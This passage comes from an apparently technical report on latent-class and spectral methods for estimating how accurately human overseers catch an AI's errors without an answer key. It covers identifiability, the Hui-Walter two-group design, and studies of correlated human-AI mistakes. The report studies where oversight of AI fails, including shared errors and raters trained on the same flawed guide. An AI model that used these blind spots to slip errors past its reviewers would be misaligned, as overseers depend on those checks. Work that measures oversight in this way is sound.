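| Settled | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.200 |

Majority vote overstates all three sensitivities because each rater helps choose the label she is scored against. Reweighting removes this advantage, although it takes a few dozen rounds here. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure", and it is sure in that no round lowers the likelihood. However, it can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running it from several starting points.

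In this example, the model's most likely label for every item matches the majority vote, so the improvement comes from the probabilities it assigns to those labels. The model weights each rater's vote by the log-odds of the rater's sensitivity plus the log-odds of their specificity, which comes to 4.3 for overseer A, 2.6 for overseer B and 4.4 for the AI. An item is almost certainly negative when only B says yes, but it still has a 16% chance of being positive when only A does.

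The weights can also be used to separate correct overrides from false ones. Overseer A and the AI disagree on 1,640 of the 10,000 items. By the sum of the weights, the AI was wrong on 920 of these and right on the other 720. The AI made 1,000 errors in all, so her catch rate is 92% (920 of 1,000) and her false-override rate is 8% (720 of 9,000).

These are the rates she would have if her blind judgments were final. For decisions she makes after seeing the AI's answer, the EM steps stay the same, but her error table needs more rows. Estimating those rows requires the extra blind readings described earlier.

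### Why three raters are enough

With three raters and two classes, the model can be solved directly, without the algorithm, using covariance. Covariance measures how much more often two raters both say yes than they would if their answers were unrelated. In the example, overseers A and B each say yes on 20% of items, so they would both say yes on 4% if their answers were unrelated. They actually both say yes on 10%, so their covariance is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06.

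Define *J* as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This is how much likelier a rater is to say yes to a positive item than to a negative one, so it equals 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. Let *z* be an item's true class, 1 or 0, and let $p_j$ be the share of items on which rater *j* says yes. Among items of class *z*, her average answer differs from $p_j$ by $J_j(z-\pi)$. If two raters err independently within each class, only the true class makes their answers move together, and so

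$$C_{ij} = J_i J_j\,E[(z-\pi)^2] = \pi(1-\pi)\,J_i J_j.$$

A strong covariance between A and B could mean that A is good or that B is. The AI can separate the two, because B's part cancels when both raters' covariances with the AI enter the calculation:

$$\frac{C_{ij}\,C_{ik}}{C_{jk}} = \pi(1-\pi)\,J_i^2.$$

Prevalence is still unknown. It comes from the third central moment *T*, which is the average over items of $(y_i-p_i)(y_j-p_j)(y_k-p_k)$, with one factor for each rater. By the same reasoning,

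$$T = J_i J_j J_k\,E[(z-\pi)^3] = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,J_i J_j J_k.$$

Dividing *T* by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels every *J*:

$$V = \frac{T}{\sqrt{C_{ij}C_{ik}C_{jk}}} = \frac{1-2\pi}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}, \qquad \pi = \frac12 - \frac{V}{2\sqrt{V^2+4}}.$$

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived an equivalent solution and remarked that they had no intuitive explanation for why prevalence depends only on *V*. A fairly simple explanation is that *V* is the skewness of the true classes. When positives are rare, the raters mostly say no together and occasionally all say yes. This lopsidedness shows how rare positives are, and it disappears at a prevalence of 50%.

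The analyst in the example sees covariances of 0.060 between A and B, 0.096 between A and the AI, and 0.064 between B and the AI, and a third central moment of 0.0288. The square root of the product of the covariances is 0.0192, so *V* = 0.0288/0.0192 = 1.5, π = 0.5 − 1.5/5 = 0.2, and π(1−π) = 0.16. For overseer A, dividing the product of A's two covariances by the third covariance gives 0.060 × 0.096/0.064 = 0.09, so $J_A = \sqrt{0.09/0.16}$ = 0.75.

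Each rater's sensitivity is then $p + (1-\pi)J$ and her specificity is $1 - p + \pi J$:

| | Share of yes answers | Covariance ratio | *J* | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 0.20 | 0.0900 | 0.75 | 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95 |
| Overseer B | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 | 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90 |
| AI | 0.26 | 0.1024 | 0.80 | 0.26 + 0.64 = 0.90 | 0.74 + 0.16 = 0.90 |

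The model recovers all seven unknowns exactly. But a mirror-image solution, with a prevalence of 0.8 and three raters who are worse than chance, fits just as well, so the analyst has to assume that most raters are better than chance.

The method uses seven observed numbers (three shares, three covariances and *T*) to find seven unknowns, which leaves no data to test the independence assumption. If the raters share errors, the covariances grow and all the raters look more accurate. Pepe and Janes saw this happen with three hearing tests on people whose true hearing status was known.

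### What later models add

The original model assumes that every item in a class is equally hard. GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each item its own difficulty. A rater with ability *a* labels an item correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-ab})$, where *b* is large for easy items and close to zero for hard ones. A rater with *a* = 2 is right 98% of the time when *b* = 2 and 60% of the time when *b* = 0.2. In its basic form, GLAD gives each rater a single ability, so it doesn't separate sensitivity from specificity.

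Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, kept the two apart. In their model, the chance that rater *j* labels item *i* correctly is

$$\lambda_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta_i(\alpha_j-\beta_i)}}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the rater's ability on positive or negative items, whichever applies, $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty, $\lambda_i$ is the chance of guessing it right, and $\delta_i$ controls how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones. Han and colleagues also exclude solutions in which raters are worse than chance, which removes the mirror image. In one of their datasets, the same five dentists checked dental X-rays for early tooth decay. The dentists differed widely in how often they reported decay, and agreed surprisingly little on the X-rays where at least one of them had reported it. Han and colleagues argue that the original model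 can't reproduce such patterns. But with three extra unknowns per item and only five ratings to fit them to, the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions about typical items, and most override logs hold fewer than five ratings per item.

Estimates are also unreliable for overseers who have judged only a few items. An overseer who has labelled ten positive items and got them all right has an observed sensitivity of 100%, but ten items are too few to justify that estimate. A Bayesian version of the model starts from a prior, an initial estimate that the data then revise. By default, Pullin and colleagues' software treats each rater as if she had already labelled eight items of each class and got 60% of them right. Ten out of ten then gives an estimate of 82%, and 300 out of 300 gives 99%. This default is too pessimistic for an AI that is right 98% of the time, but it has little effect after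 a few hundred items.

The prior can also come from the other raters. A hierarchical version of the model estimates how error rates vary across the group and pulls each person's estimated rates towards the group average, most strongly for people who have rated few items. The homogeneous version takes this to the extreme by giving everyone the same table of error rates, so it can't identify weak overseers. Pullin and colleagues note that the hierarchical version generally predicts better than the original.

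A strong prior can make a bad rater look reliable. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for audio-visual AI, combined labels from crowd workers and in-house experts and gave each expert a prior equivalent to 50 correct labels. If an expert labelled 50 items of one class and got 40 right, their estimated accuracy on that class would be 90% rather than 80%. The project also had a subset of items with trusted labels to anchor the estimates, a safeguard that many organisations lack.

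Raykar and colleagues studied computer-aided cancer diagnosis, where finding the correct answer may require a biopsy. They trained a classifier (a program that predicts an item's class from its measured features) while estimating the radiologists' error rates. The classifier replaces the single prevalence π with a separate probability for each item, which helps when only one or two people have rated it. In their experiments, joint training gave better labels and a better classifier than estimating the labels first. *Deep learning from crowds* replaces EM's alternating steps with an extra neural-network layer that fits the raters' errors during ordinary training, with results comparable to or better than EM. An organisation shouldn't use the AI under review as the classifier, because training on the overseers' labels would teach it their mistakes.

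Spectral methods extend the three-rater solution to larger groups. With ten raters there are 45 covariances, and each rater's *J* can be estimated from 36 different trios. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, combined these estimates by putting the covariances in a matrix. Each off-diagonal entry equals π(1−π) times the product of two raters' *J*'s, so the leading eigenvector gives all the *J*'s up to a common scale, which is enough to rank the raters without knowing the prevalence. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, added the third moments, which determine the prevalence and therefore each rater's sensitivity and specificity.

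These methods can't get stuck the way EM can, but they use the data less efficiently. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, therefore started EM from a spectral estimate and proved that the combination comes close to the best accuracy any method could achieve, given enough raters and items. They tested it on five datasets with known answers, including bird identification and the relevance of web pages. The combination mislabelled between 7% and 30% of items, compared with 10% to 35% for a majority vote. EM started from a majority vote came within about one percentage point of the combination on every dataset. Parisi and colleagues got better results with a spectral start in their own tests, so both starting points are worth trying.

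### Language models among the raters

Recent projects have used models of this kind with people and language models as raters. In Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, 203 travel experts compared 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair, and an automated evaluator that combines fixed rules with a language model's scores judged the same kind of pair. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time. The researchers used a much simpler model than Dawid-Skene, in which all experts are equally reliable and their errors fall evenly on the other answers. With three possible answers, a reliability of *r* gives an agreement rate of

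$$r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}.$$

Setting this agreement probability to 0.7169 gives an expert accuracy of *r* = 83.9%. The evaluator agreed with the experts on 60.29% of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be the experts' mistakes, so the same model estimates the evaluator's accuracy at 68.9%.

That correction is probably too generous. The 60.29% measures agreement with the majority of three experts, which should be more reliable than a single expert, but the arithmetic uses a single expert's reliability. Preferences between itineraries also differ from diagnoses, because two experts may disagree over taste without either being mistaken.

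In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) had two language models sort about 35,000 comments by programmers into six types of task, then combined the answers with the full Dawid-Skene model, fitted by EM. The two models' answers give only 35 independent numbers from which to estimate 65 unknowns, so the result depends heavily on 500 comments that two people coded by hand to guide the labelling. A blind human rater on a random sample would have made the models' agreement more informative.

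### How many items, and how much overlap

Even if the model is right, its estimates can be quite imprecise. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. For the worked example, the large-sample standard errors are as follows, assuming that all three raters judge every item:

| | True value | 300 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items | 1,000 items with an answer key |
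|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.090 | 0.049 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| Overseer A's specificity | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| AI's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

With 1,000 items, a 95% interval for overseer A's sensitivity runs from about 0.70 to 0.90. That might distinguish her from overseer B, whose true sensitivity is 0.60, but not from a colleague at 0.85. An answer key would give the same precision with a third as many items. About 80% of the variance in her estimate comes from the items on which she says no while B and the AI both say yes, and there are only about 29 of these in every 1,000.

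Her catch rate of 92% has a standard error of only 1.7 percentage points with 1,000 items. This is suspiciously small, because using an answer key to count how many of the AI's 100 errors she caught would give a standard error of 2.7 points. The extra precision comes from the independence assumption. The model estimates her skill from all 1,000 items and assumes that she is just as good on the ones the AI gets wrong.

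The precision of an overseer's estimated sensitivity depends on how many positive items she has judged. Zhang and colleagues proved that the squared error in a rater's estimated error rates for a class shrinks in proportion to 1/(*c·w·N*), where *c* is the share of items she rated, *w* is the share of items in that class and *N* is the number of items. They also proved that no method can improve on this scaling. If an overseer reviews 1,000 items and 2% are positive, her sensitivity is estimated from only 20 items. Even with an answer key, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points for a true sensitivity of 0.80. The formula is better for comparing designs than for setting sample sizes, because its guaranteed margins are very wide. With 100 raters who each label all of 1,000 items, half of them positive, the guarantee would still allow an estimated sensitivity to be off by 0.66.

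In practice, results can be far better than that. Zhang and colleagues simulated this setting with 100 raters who were right 60% of the time on average. When every rater labelled every item, EM mislabelled 0.01% of items, compared with 1.6% for a majority vote. When each rater labelled a random fifth of the items, the error rates were 7.6% for EM and 18.9% for a majority vote. But even then each item received about 20 labels, which few organisations could pay for.

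With only two or three overseers, how items are assigned matters a lot. Suppose an organisation can collect 2,000 blind readings from a stream of 10,000 items. If it gives A and B separate random samples of 1,000 each, they will have only about 100 items in common. Their covariance of 0.060 then has a standard error of 0.021, by a formula from Parisi and colleagues. If both read the same random 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.007. Organisations usually assign each item to only one person, which is efficient but leaves almost no shared items for estimating accuracy.

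The partner also has to be reasonably accurate. If B had a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.60, her covariance with A would be only 0.012, with a standard error of about 0.006 on 1,000 shared items. The formula for the AI's *J* divides by that covariance, so the AI's estimated accuracy would vary widely from sample to sample.

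## Checking that the data can determine the answer

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise only if the data can determine a single answer. Statisticians call a model identifiable when only one set of parameter values could have produced the observed distribution of data. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) describe parameters as identifiable if an analyst could work them out from the true share of every pattern of answers, which she would know if she had unlimited data.

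### Counting numbers and unknowns

For yes-or-no items, comparing the number of unknowns with the number of free values in the data quickly rules out many designs. *R* raters who judge the same items can produce $2^R$ patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so the data contain $2^R-1$ free values. Under conditional independence, the unknowns are a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater plus one prevalence, for a total of $2R+1$.

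| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free numbers | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Unknowns | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The count depends on conditional independence; without it, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains, the data generally leave a range of answers.

One overseer and one AI are two numbers short even if the overseer judges blind (and four short if she sees the AI's answer first). Suppose overseer A and the AI from the earlier example judge 1,000 items. Both say yes on 148, only A does on 52, only the AI does on 112, and neither does on 688. Every row of this table produces those counts:

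| | Prevalence | A's sensitivity | A's specificity | AI's sensitivity | AI's specificity | A's catch rate | A's false-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 92% | 8% |
| An alternative | 25% | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 84% | 11% |
| Perfect overseer | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect AI | 26% | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | no errors to catch | 16% |

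In the second row, for instance, the share of items on which both say yes is 0.25 × 0.68 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.148, the same as with the true values.

*Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews how medical researchers have dealt with this shortage. They usually treat one rater's sensitivity and specificity as known. If the analyst knew that both were 0.90 for the AI, its 26% share of yes answers would imply a prevalence of 20%, and its covariance with A would then determine A's error rates. A validation study could measure the AI's sensitivity and specificity if it used the same version of the AI on similar items.

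It is riskier to assume that a trusted person makes no mistakes. If the analyst uses A as the answer key, she gets the "perfect overseer" row, and the AI's estimated sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.74 because A's mistakes count against it. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, warned of the same problem in scoring a computer's diagnoses against a physician's.

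### Label swapping

With three raters, there are as many independent observed frequencies as unknowns, but the solution is not unique. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proves that if the raters err independently and every pattern of answers occurs, there are exactly two solutions, one of which is correct. The other swaps the two classes, so prevalence π becomes 1−π, each sensitivity becomes one minus the old specificity, and each specificity becomes one minus the old sensitivity.

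In the earlier example, this exchange produces the mirror-image solution, in which overseer A labels only 5% of the positives and 20% of the negatives correctly. No amount of data can distinguish the true version from the swapped one. Statisticians call this label swapping. With *r* classes there are *r*! equivalent versions, or 24 for the anaesthetists' four grades.

The analyst can rule out the swapped version by assuming only that one rater is better than chance, meaning that the rater's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is positive. The signs of the covariances then show whether each of the other raters is better or worse than chance, since two raters on the same side of chance have a positive covariance. A negative covariance is a reason to check the log's coding, because "yes" may mean "safe" in one field and "unsafe" in another.

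A rater can be better than chance in this sense and still be wrong most of the time on one class. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge whether responses agreed with a reference answer, and compared the verdicts with human labels. The smallest model accepted 79% of the wrong responses in one condition, yet its *J* was slightly positive, at 0.09. Software that forces every error rate below 50% would exclude the correct solution for such a rater.

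The assumption that *J* is positive can also be false. In 7 of Zhang and Martinez's 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, *J* was zero or negative, and the latent-class model, which relied on this assumption, tended to rank wrong responses above right ones. If the analyst leaves the assumption out, Bayesian software may switch between the two versions and average them, so that prevalences of 20% and 80% become a meaningless 50%.

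### Two raters and two groups of items

Three blind readings per item are expensive. Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if they judge two groups of items with different prevalences and each rater's error rates are the same in both groups. Each group gives three independent proportions, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

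Their example used results from the Mantoux and Tine skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a southern US school district and 1,322 at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The close match is encouraging, but those patients came from the same sanatorium study, and two skin tests may well fail on the same people.

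In an AI deployment, the groups could be two product lines or two risk tiers. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies the method to deployed classifiers and suggests using data centres or regions as the groups. The two raters can again be the AI and a blind overseer.

Another option is to define the true class as whether the AI's output is wrong. Two overseers then review the same outputs without seeing each other's decisions. Prevalence becomes the AI's error rate *e*, sensitivity becomes the catch rate *s*, one minus specificity becomes the false-override rate *f*, and *J* = *s* − *f*. This version also suits work such as code review, where the overseer must see the output to judge it. The overseers must still err independently, and they may not if the same persuasive explanation misleads both.

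Suppose they reject the following numbers of outputs per 1,000:

| | Product line 1 | Product line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by overseer A | 200 | 80 |
| Rejected by overseer B | 200 | 120 |
| Rejected by both | 100 | 24 |

Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the differences between each overseer's rejection rates in the two lines, and let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the overseers' covariances. If their error rates are the same in both lines, then

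$$\Delta_A = (e_1-e_2)J_A, \qquad \Delta_B = (e_1-e_2)J_B, \qquad C_g = e_g(1-e_g)J_AJ_B.$$

Taking line 1 to be the one with more AI errors, the solution is

$$m = \frac{C_1-C_2}{\Delta_A\Delta_B}, \qquad e_1-e_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m^2+2(C_1+C_2)/(\Delta_A\Delta_B)}}, \qquad e_1+e_2 = 1-m(e_1-e_2).$$

Here $\Delta_A$ = 0.12, $\Delta_B$ = 0.08, $C_1$ = 0.06 and $C_2$ = 0.0144, so *m* = 4.75. The AI's error rates therefore differ by 0.16 and add up to 0.24, so they are 20% and 4%. For overseer A, *J* = 0.12/0.16 = 0.75, her false-override rate is 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.75 = 5%, and her catch rate is 80%. The same steps give B a catch rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 10%.

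### When error rates differ between groups

The weak point of this design is the requirement that each overseer have the same error rates in both lines. An overseer may check more carefully when one output in five is wrong than when one in twenty-five is. Suppose that in line 2 the catch rates fall to 60% for A and 40% for B, while their false-override rates stay the same. The formulas then give catch rates of 82% for A and 63% for B in both lines, which hides the decline. They also put the AI's error rate in line 2 at 1.6%, when it is really 4%. The analyst can't detect these errors from the fit, which is still perfect because the model has six unknowns and only six numbers to match.

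*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) found a similar bias in simulations. When a test's sensitivity differed between populations, the estimate moved towards the sensitivity in the higher-prevalence population, which supplied most of the evidence about positives.

Error rates can also differ between groups because the items differ. Walter and Irwig point out that mammography may work less well in some age groups because breast density changes with age. The AI's error rate probably differs between its high-confidence and low-confidence outputs, which is a reason to split them by confidence, but people may find the confident errors harder to spot. If there are no natural groups, Slote and Lee suggest forming them by statistical clustering, but this could also separate easy items from hard ones. A third product line would give nine numbers for seven unknowns, leaving some room to check the assumption.

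### More than two classes

With more classes, the raters have to tell all of them apart. The classic result for three raters is a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, which Allman and colleagues build on. The Kruskal rank of a rater's error table, with one row per true class, is the largest number *k* such that, in every set of *k* rows, no row is a weighted combination of the others. The parameters are identifiable, apart from label swapping, if every class occurs and

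$$k_1+k_2+k_3 \ge 2r+2,$$

where *r* is the number of classes. In plain words, each class needs its own pattern of answers, and no class should look like a blend of others, though strong raters can partly make up for a weak one.

With two classes, the three raters' ranks must add up to at least 6 and none can exceed 2, so each rater must respond differently to positives and negatives. With three classes, such as harmless, borderline and harmful, the total must be at least 8. Three raters who use all three labels well reach 9. If one of them treats borderline items exactly like harmless ones, her rank falls to 1 and the total falls to 7, which is too low. The total is also at most 7 if two overseers answer only "harmful" or "not harmful" and the AI uses all three labels.

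Allman and colleagues extended the theorem to larger groups by combining raters. Two yes-or-no raters have four possible joint answers, so together they can act as one rater with four labels. For $r$ classes, $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ yes-or-no raters are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three raters for two classes, five for three or four classes, and seven for five to eight. With this many raters, the parameters are generically identifiable, meaning they can be recovered except at special values that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. A rater with *J* exactly zero is one such exception.

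Several solutions can fit the data even when there are at least as many free numbers as unknowns. Three classes and four yes-or-no raters give 15 free numbers and 14 unknowns, but the statistician Leo Goodman showed that infinitely many solutions fit. Even when the number of solutions is finite, some may differ by more than swapped labels. Zhang and Martinez modelled a language model's repeated verdicts on the same item, with one extra unknown for how strongly the verdicts are correlated. Four verdicts per item give four free numbers and four unknowns. Yet a prevalence of 50% with a false-acceptance rate of 15% produces exactly the same data as a prevalence of 25% with a false-acceptance rate of 38%, once the other two unknowns are adjusted. Collecting a fifth verdict per item makes it possible to tell these two solutions apart.

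### Data that barely determine the answer

Real parameters almost never fall exactly on an exception, but they often come close. The estimates then vary widely from sample to sample even though the model is identifiable in theory.

Raters close to chance are a common cause. In Zhang and Martinez's study, the estimated prevalence was off by an average of 34 percentage points when *J* was below 0.2, and by 3 points when it was above 0.8. Half of the first group had a *J* of zero or less, which widens the gap. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) covers a related problem, in which a language model judges another model's answers and the analyst corrects for the judge's known error rates. The variance of the corrected accuracy is proportional to 1/*J*², so halving *J* quadruples the variance.

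A rater with a small *J* can still look accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but by Choi and colleagues' formula, measuring its error rates would take four times as many human labels as simply checking the answers. Overseers who approve nearly everything can also look accurate despite a small *J*. If an AI errs on 10% of outputs and an overseer approves 97%, she can catch at most 30% of the errors, so her *J* is at most 0.30.

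Very rare AI errors leave little data for estimating a catch rate. If the AI in the product-line example erred on 1% of outputs, the covariance between the two overseers would be 0.0037, with a standard error of 0.0028 on 1,000 shared items, so the analyst could hardly distinguish it from zero. The required sample can be very large. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a test for bovine tuberculosis, calculates that 50,000 samples from two populations would determine a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

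Hui and Walter's design gives imprecise estimates when the groups have similar prevalences. If the AI's error rate in line 2 were 15% rather than 4%, overseer B's rejection rates in the two lines would differ by only 2.5 percentage points. With 1,000 items per line, the standard error of that difference is 1.7 points. If the AI's error rates in the two lines were equal, the second line would only repeat the first, leaving three numbers to estimate five unknowns.

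If overseers never judge the same items, the data can't determine all the unknowns, however many overseers there are. Suppose *n* overseers judge blind, each on her own random sample, and share items only with the AI. The data provide the share of yes answers for each overseer and for the AI, plus *n* covariances with the AI. That gives 2*n*+1 numbers for 2*n*+3 unknowns, and each additional overseer adds two numbers and two unknowns, so the gap remains. The analyst can still tell which overseers are better, because dividing one overseer's covariance with the AI by another's cancels the AI's *J*. In the earlier example, that ratio is 0.096/0.064, so A's *J* is 1.5 times B's.

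Escalation queues make the answer harder to determine, because a second reviewer who sees only what the first rejected adds two unknowns but only one new number to estimate them from. Walter and Irwig show this for medical tests given in sequence.

### When the latent class is not the truth

Even an identifiable model can estimate the wrong thing precisely. The latent class is only the grouping that best accounts for the ratings, so if all the raters follow the same mistaken rule, the estimated classes will reflect that rule rather than the correct answers.

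Suppose a platform forbids selling drugs, but its training guide tells moderators to remove any post that names a drug, and the AI learned from their labels. Out of 1,000 posts, 200 name a drug and 100 of those are selling it. The overseers and the AI apply the guide with the error rates from the earlier three-rater example. The model estimates a prevalence of 20% and a catch rate of 92% for overseer A. Under the platform's actual policy, the prevalence is 10% and the AI is wrong on 180 posts. Overseer A disagrees with it on 102 of those, a catch rate of 57%. Adding a fourth rater trained on the same guide wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would fit her answers perfectly too.

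The error was milder for the hearing tests that Pepe and Janes examined. The latent-class model estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, when it was really 42%. Under the model, a person was likely to be impaired if at least two of the three tests were positive. Classifying people by that rule mislabelled 42% of those with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing. In *Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach*, Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues (2005) compared the two-group method with standard ones and concluded that it may be more useful for assessing agreement than diagnostic performance.

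Agreement alone rules out very little. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree on a test can't both have a perfect score, but if they agree on everything, any score from 0% to 100% remains possible.

### Checks to run before fitting

1. Write down what the true class means and who could settle a disputed item. If the raters all learned from the same guide, have someone compare it with the actual policy.
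2. Count the free numbers and the unknowns for the log as it is, including who judged which items and who saw whose answers. For three or more classes, check Kruskal's condition too.
3. Calculate the covariance and its standard error for every pair of raters who share items. Investigate negative values, and collect more shared items where the covariance is within about two standard errors of zero.
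4. If using two groups, check that each rater's share of yes answers clearly differs between them, and write down why her error rates should be the same in both.
5. Estimate each rater's *J* from a small set of items with known answers. Zhang and Martinez found that judgments about individual items became markedly worse when *J* was below about 0.5 and unreliable below about 0.2.
6. Simulate a log of the planned size from plausible error rates, fit the model from several starting points, and see how closely it recovers the values that went in.

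## Measuring how often humans and AI make the same mistakes

When an overseer and an AI make the same mistake on a yes-or-no item, the log records an agreement, which a latent-class model counts as evidence that both are right. Measuring how often this happens requires items with known answers, which several studies from 2026 have collected.

### The joint-error formula

Suppose one rater is wrong on a share $p_1$ of items and another on a share $p_2$. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on a share $p_1p_2$. In general,

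$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two raters' errors, with each item counted as 1 if the rater gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the raters fail on exactly the same items.

Even a small correlation between human and AI errors can greatly increase the number of mistakes they share. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that checks 1,000 cases against a reference standard and finds clinicians wrong on 9.5% and a language model wrong on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong on 1.5%. The correlation (ρ) is only 0.10, but it about doubles the number of shared errors. If the cases were yes-or-no questions, clinicians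 would catch 80% of the model's errors instead of 90.5%. The effect grows as errors become rarer. If clinicians and the model were each wrong on 1% of cases, the same ρ would make shared errors about eleven times as common as they would be if errors were independent.

Rare shared errors are also hard to measure. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. But if the human's and the AI's errors were independent, 1,000 cases would contain only about seven shared errors. By their calculation, a human and an AI with independent errors would pass the test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

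### Why errors coincide

Raters can make errors on the same items because some items are harder for everyone. Suppose 80% of items are easy and each rater gets 5% of those wrong, while the other 20% are hard and each rater gets 40% of those wrong, with errors independent within each group. Each rater is then wrong on 12% of all items, and both are wrong on 3.4%, compared with the 1.4% that independence would predict. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.19. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program a million times each and found that they failed together far more often than chance would explain. In mammography, lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose also tend to be hard for AI.

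Both raters may also lack the same information. If an X-ray doesn't show a tumour, neither the radiologist nor the AI can find it. Forecasting is probably the extreme case. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found an error correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social-science experiments. These are correlations between numerical errors, and when an event surprises everybody, all the forecasts miss in the same direction. Asking the model to argue against the obvious view reduced the correlation on future events from 0.96 to 0.50, but only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation.

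In Amin and colleagues' model, the share of the AI's information that the human already has stays roughly constant as the AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. A more capable AI therefore won't necessarily overlap less with its overseer.

Ambiguous rules also cause shared mistakes. If a policy has two plausible readings, an overseer and an AI may both choose the unintended one. Training an AI on human labels can have the same effect, as it did in the drug-policy example. Amoei and colleagues suggest that language models trained on medical writing may learn the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians.

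An AI can also copy the person it is supposed to be checking. In 58 cases from a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model reproduced all of the clinician's listed diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. The overseer and the AI should therefore each commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

### Humans and models on 3,957 safety-relevant items

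*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements on work resembling AI oversight. The researchers assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers recruited 416 people online and collected 35,613 judgments. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered every item five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its answer.

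Without AI help, the human committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If the errors had been independent, they would have coincided on 13.0% of items. Shared errors were 1.7 times as common as that. The formula gives ρ = 0.39 for the whole set. On the 3,163 items reserved for testing, Shi and colleagues report ρ = 0.41 for human-model pairs and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini.

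People were therefore more useful for correcting Sonnet than their accuracy suggests. They were less accurate overall than Gemini, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

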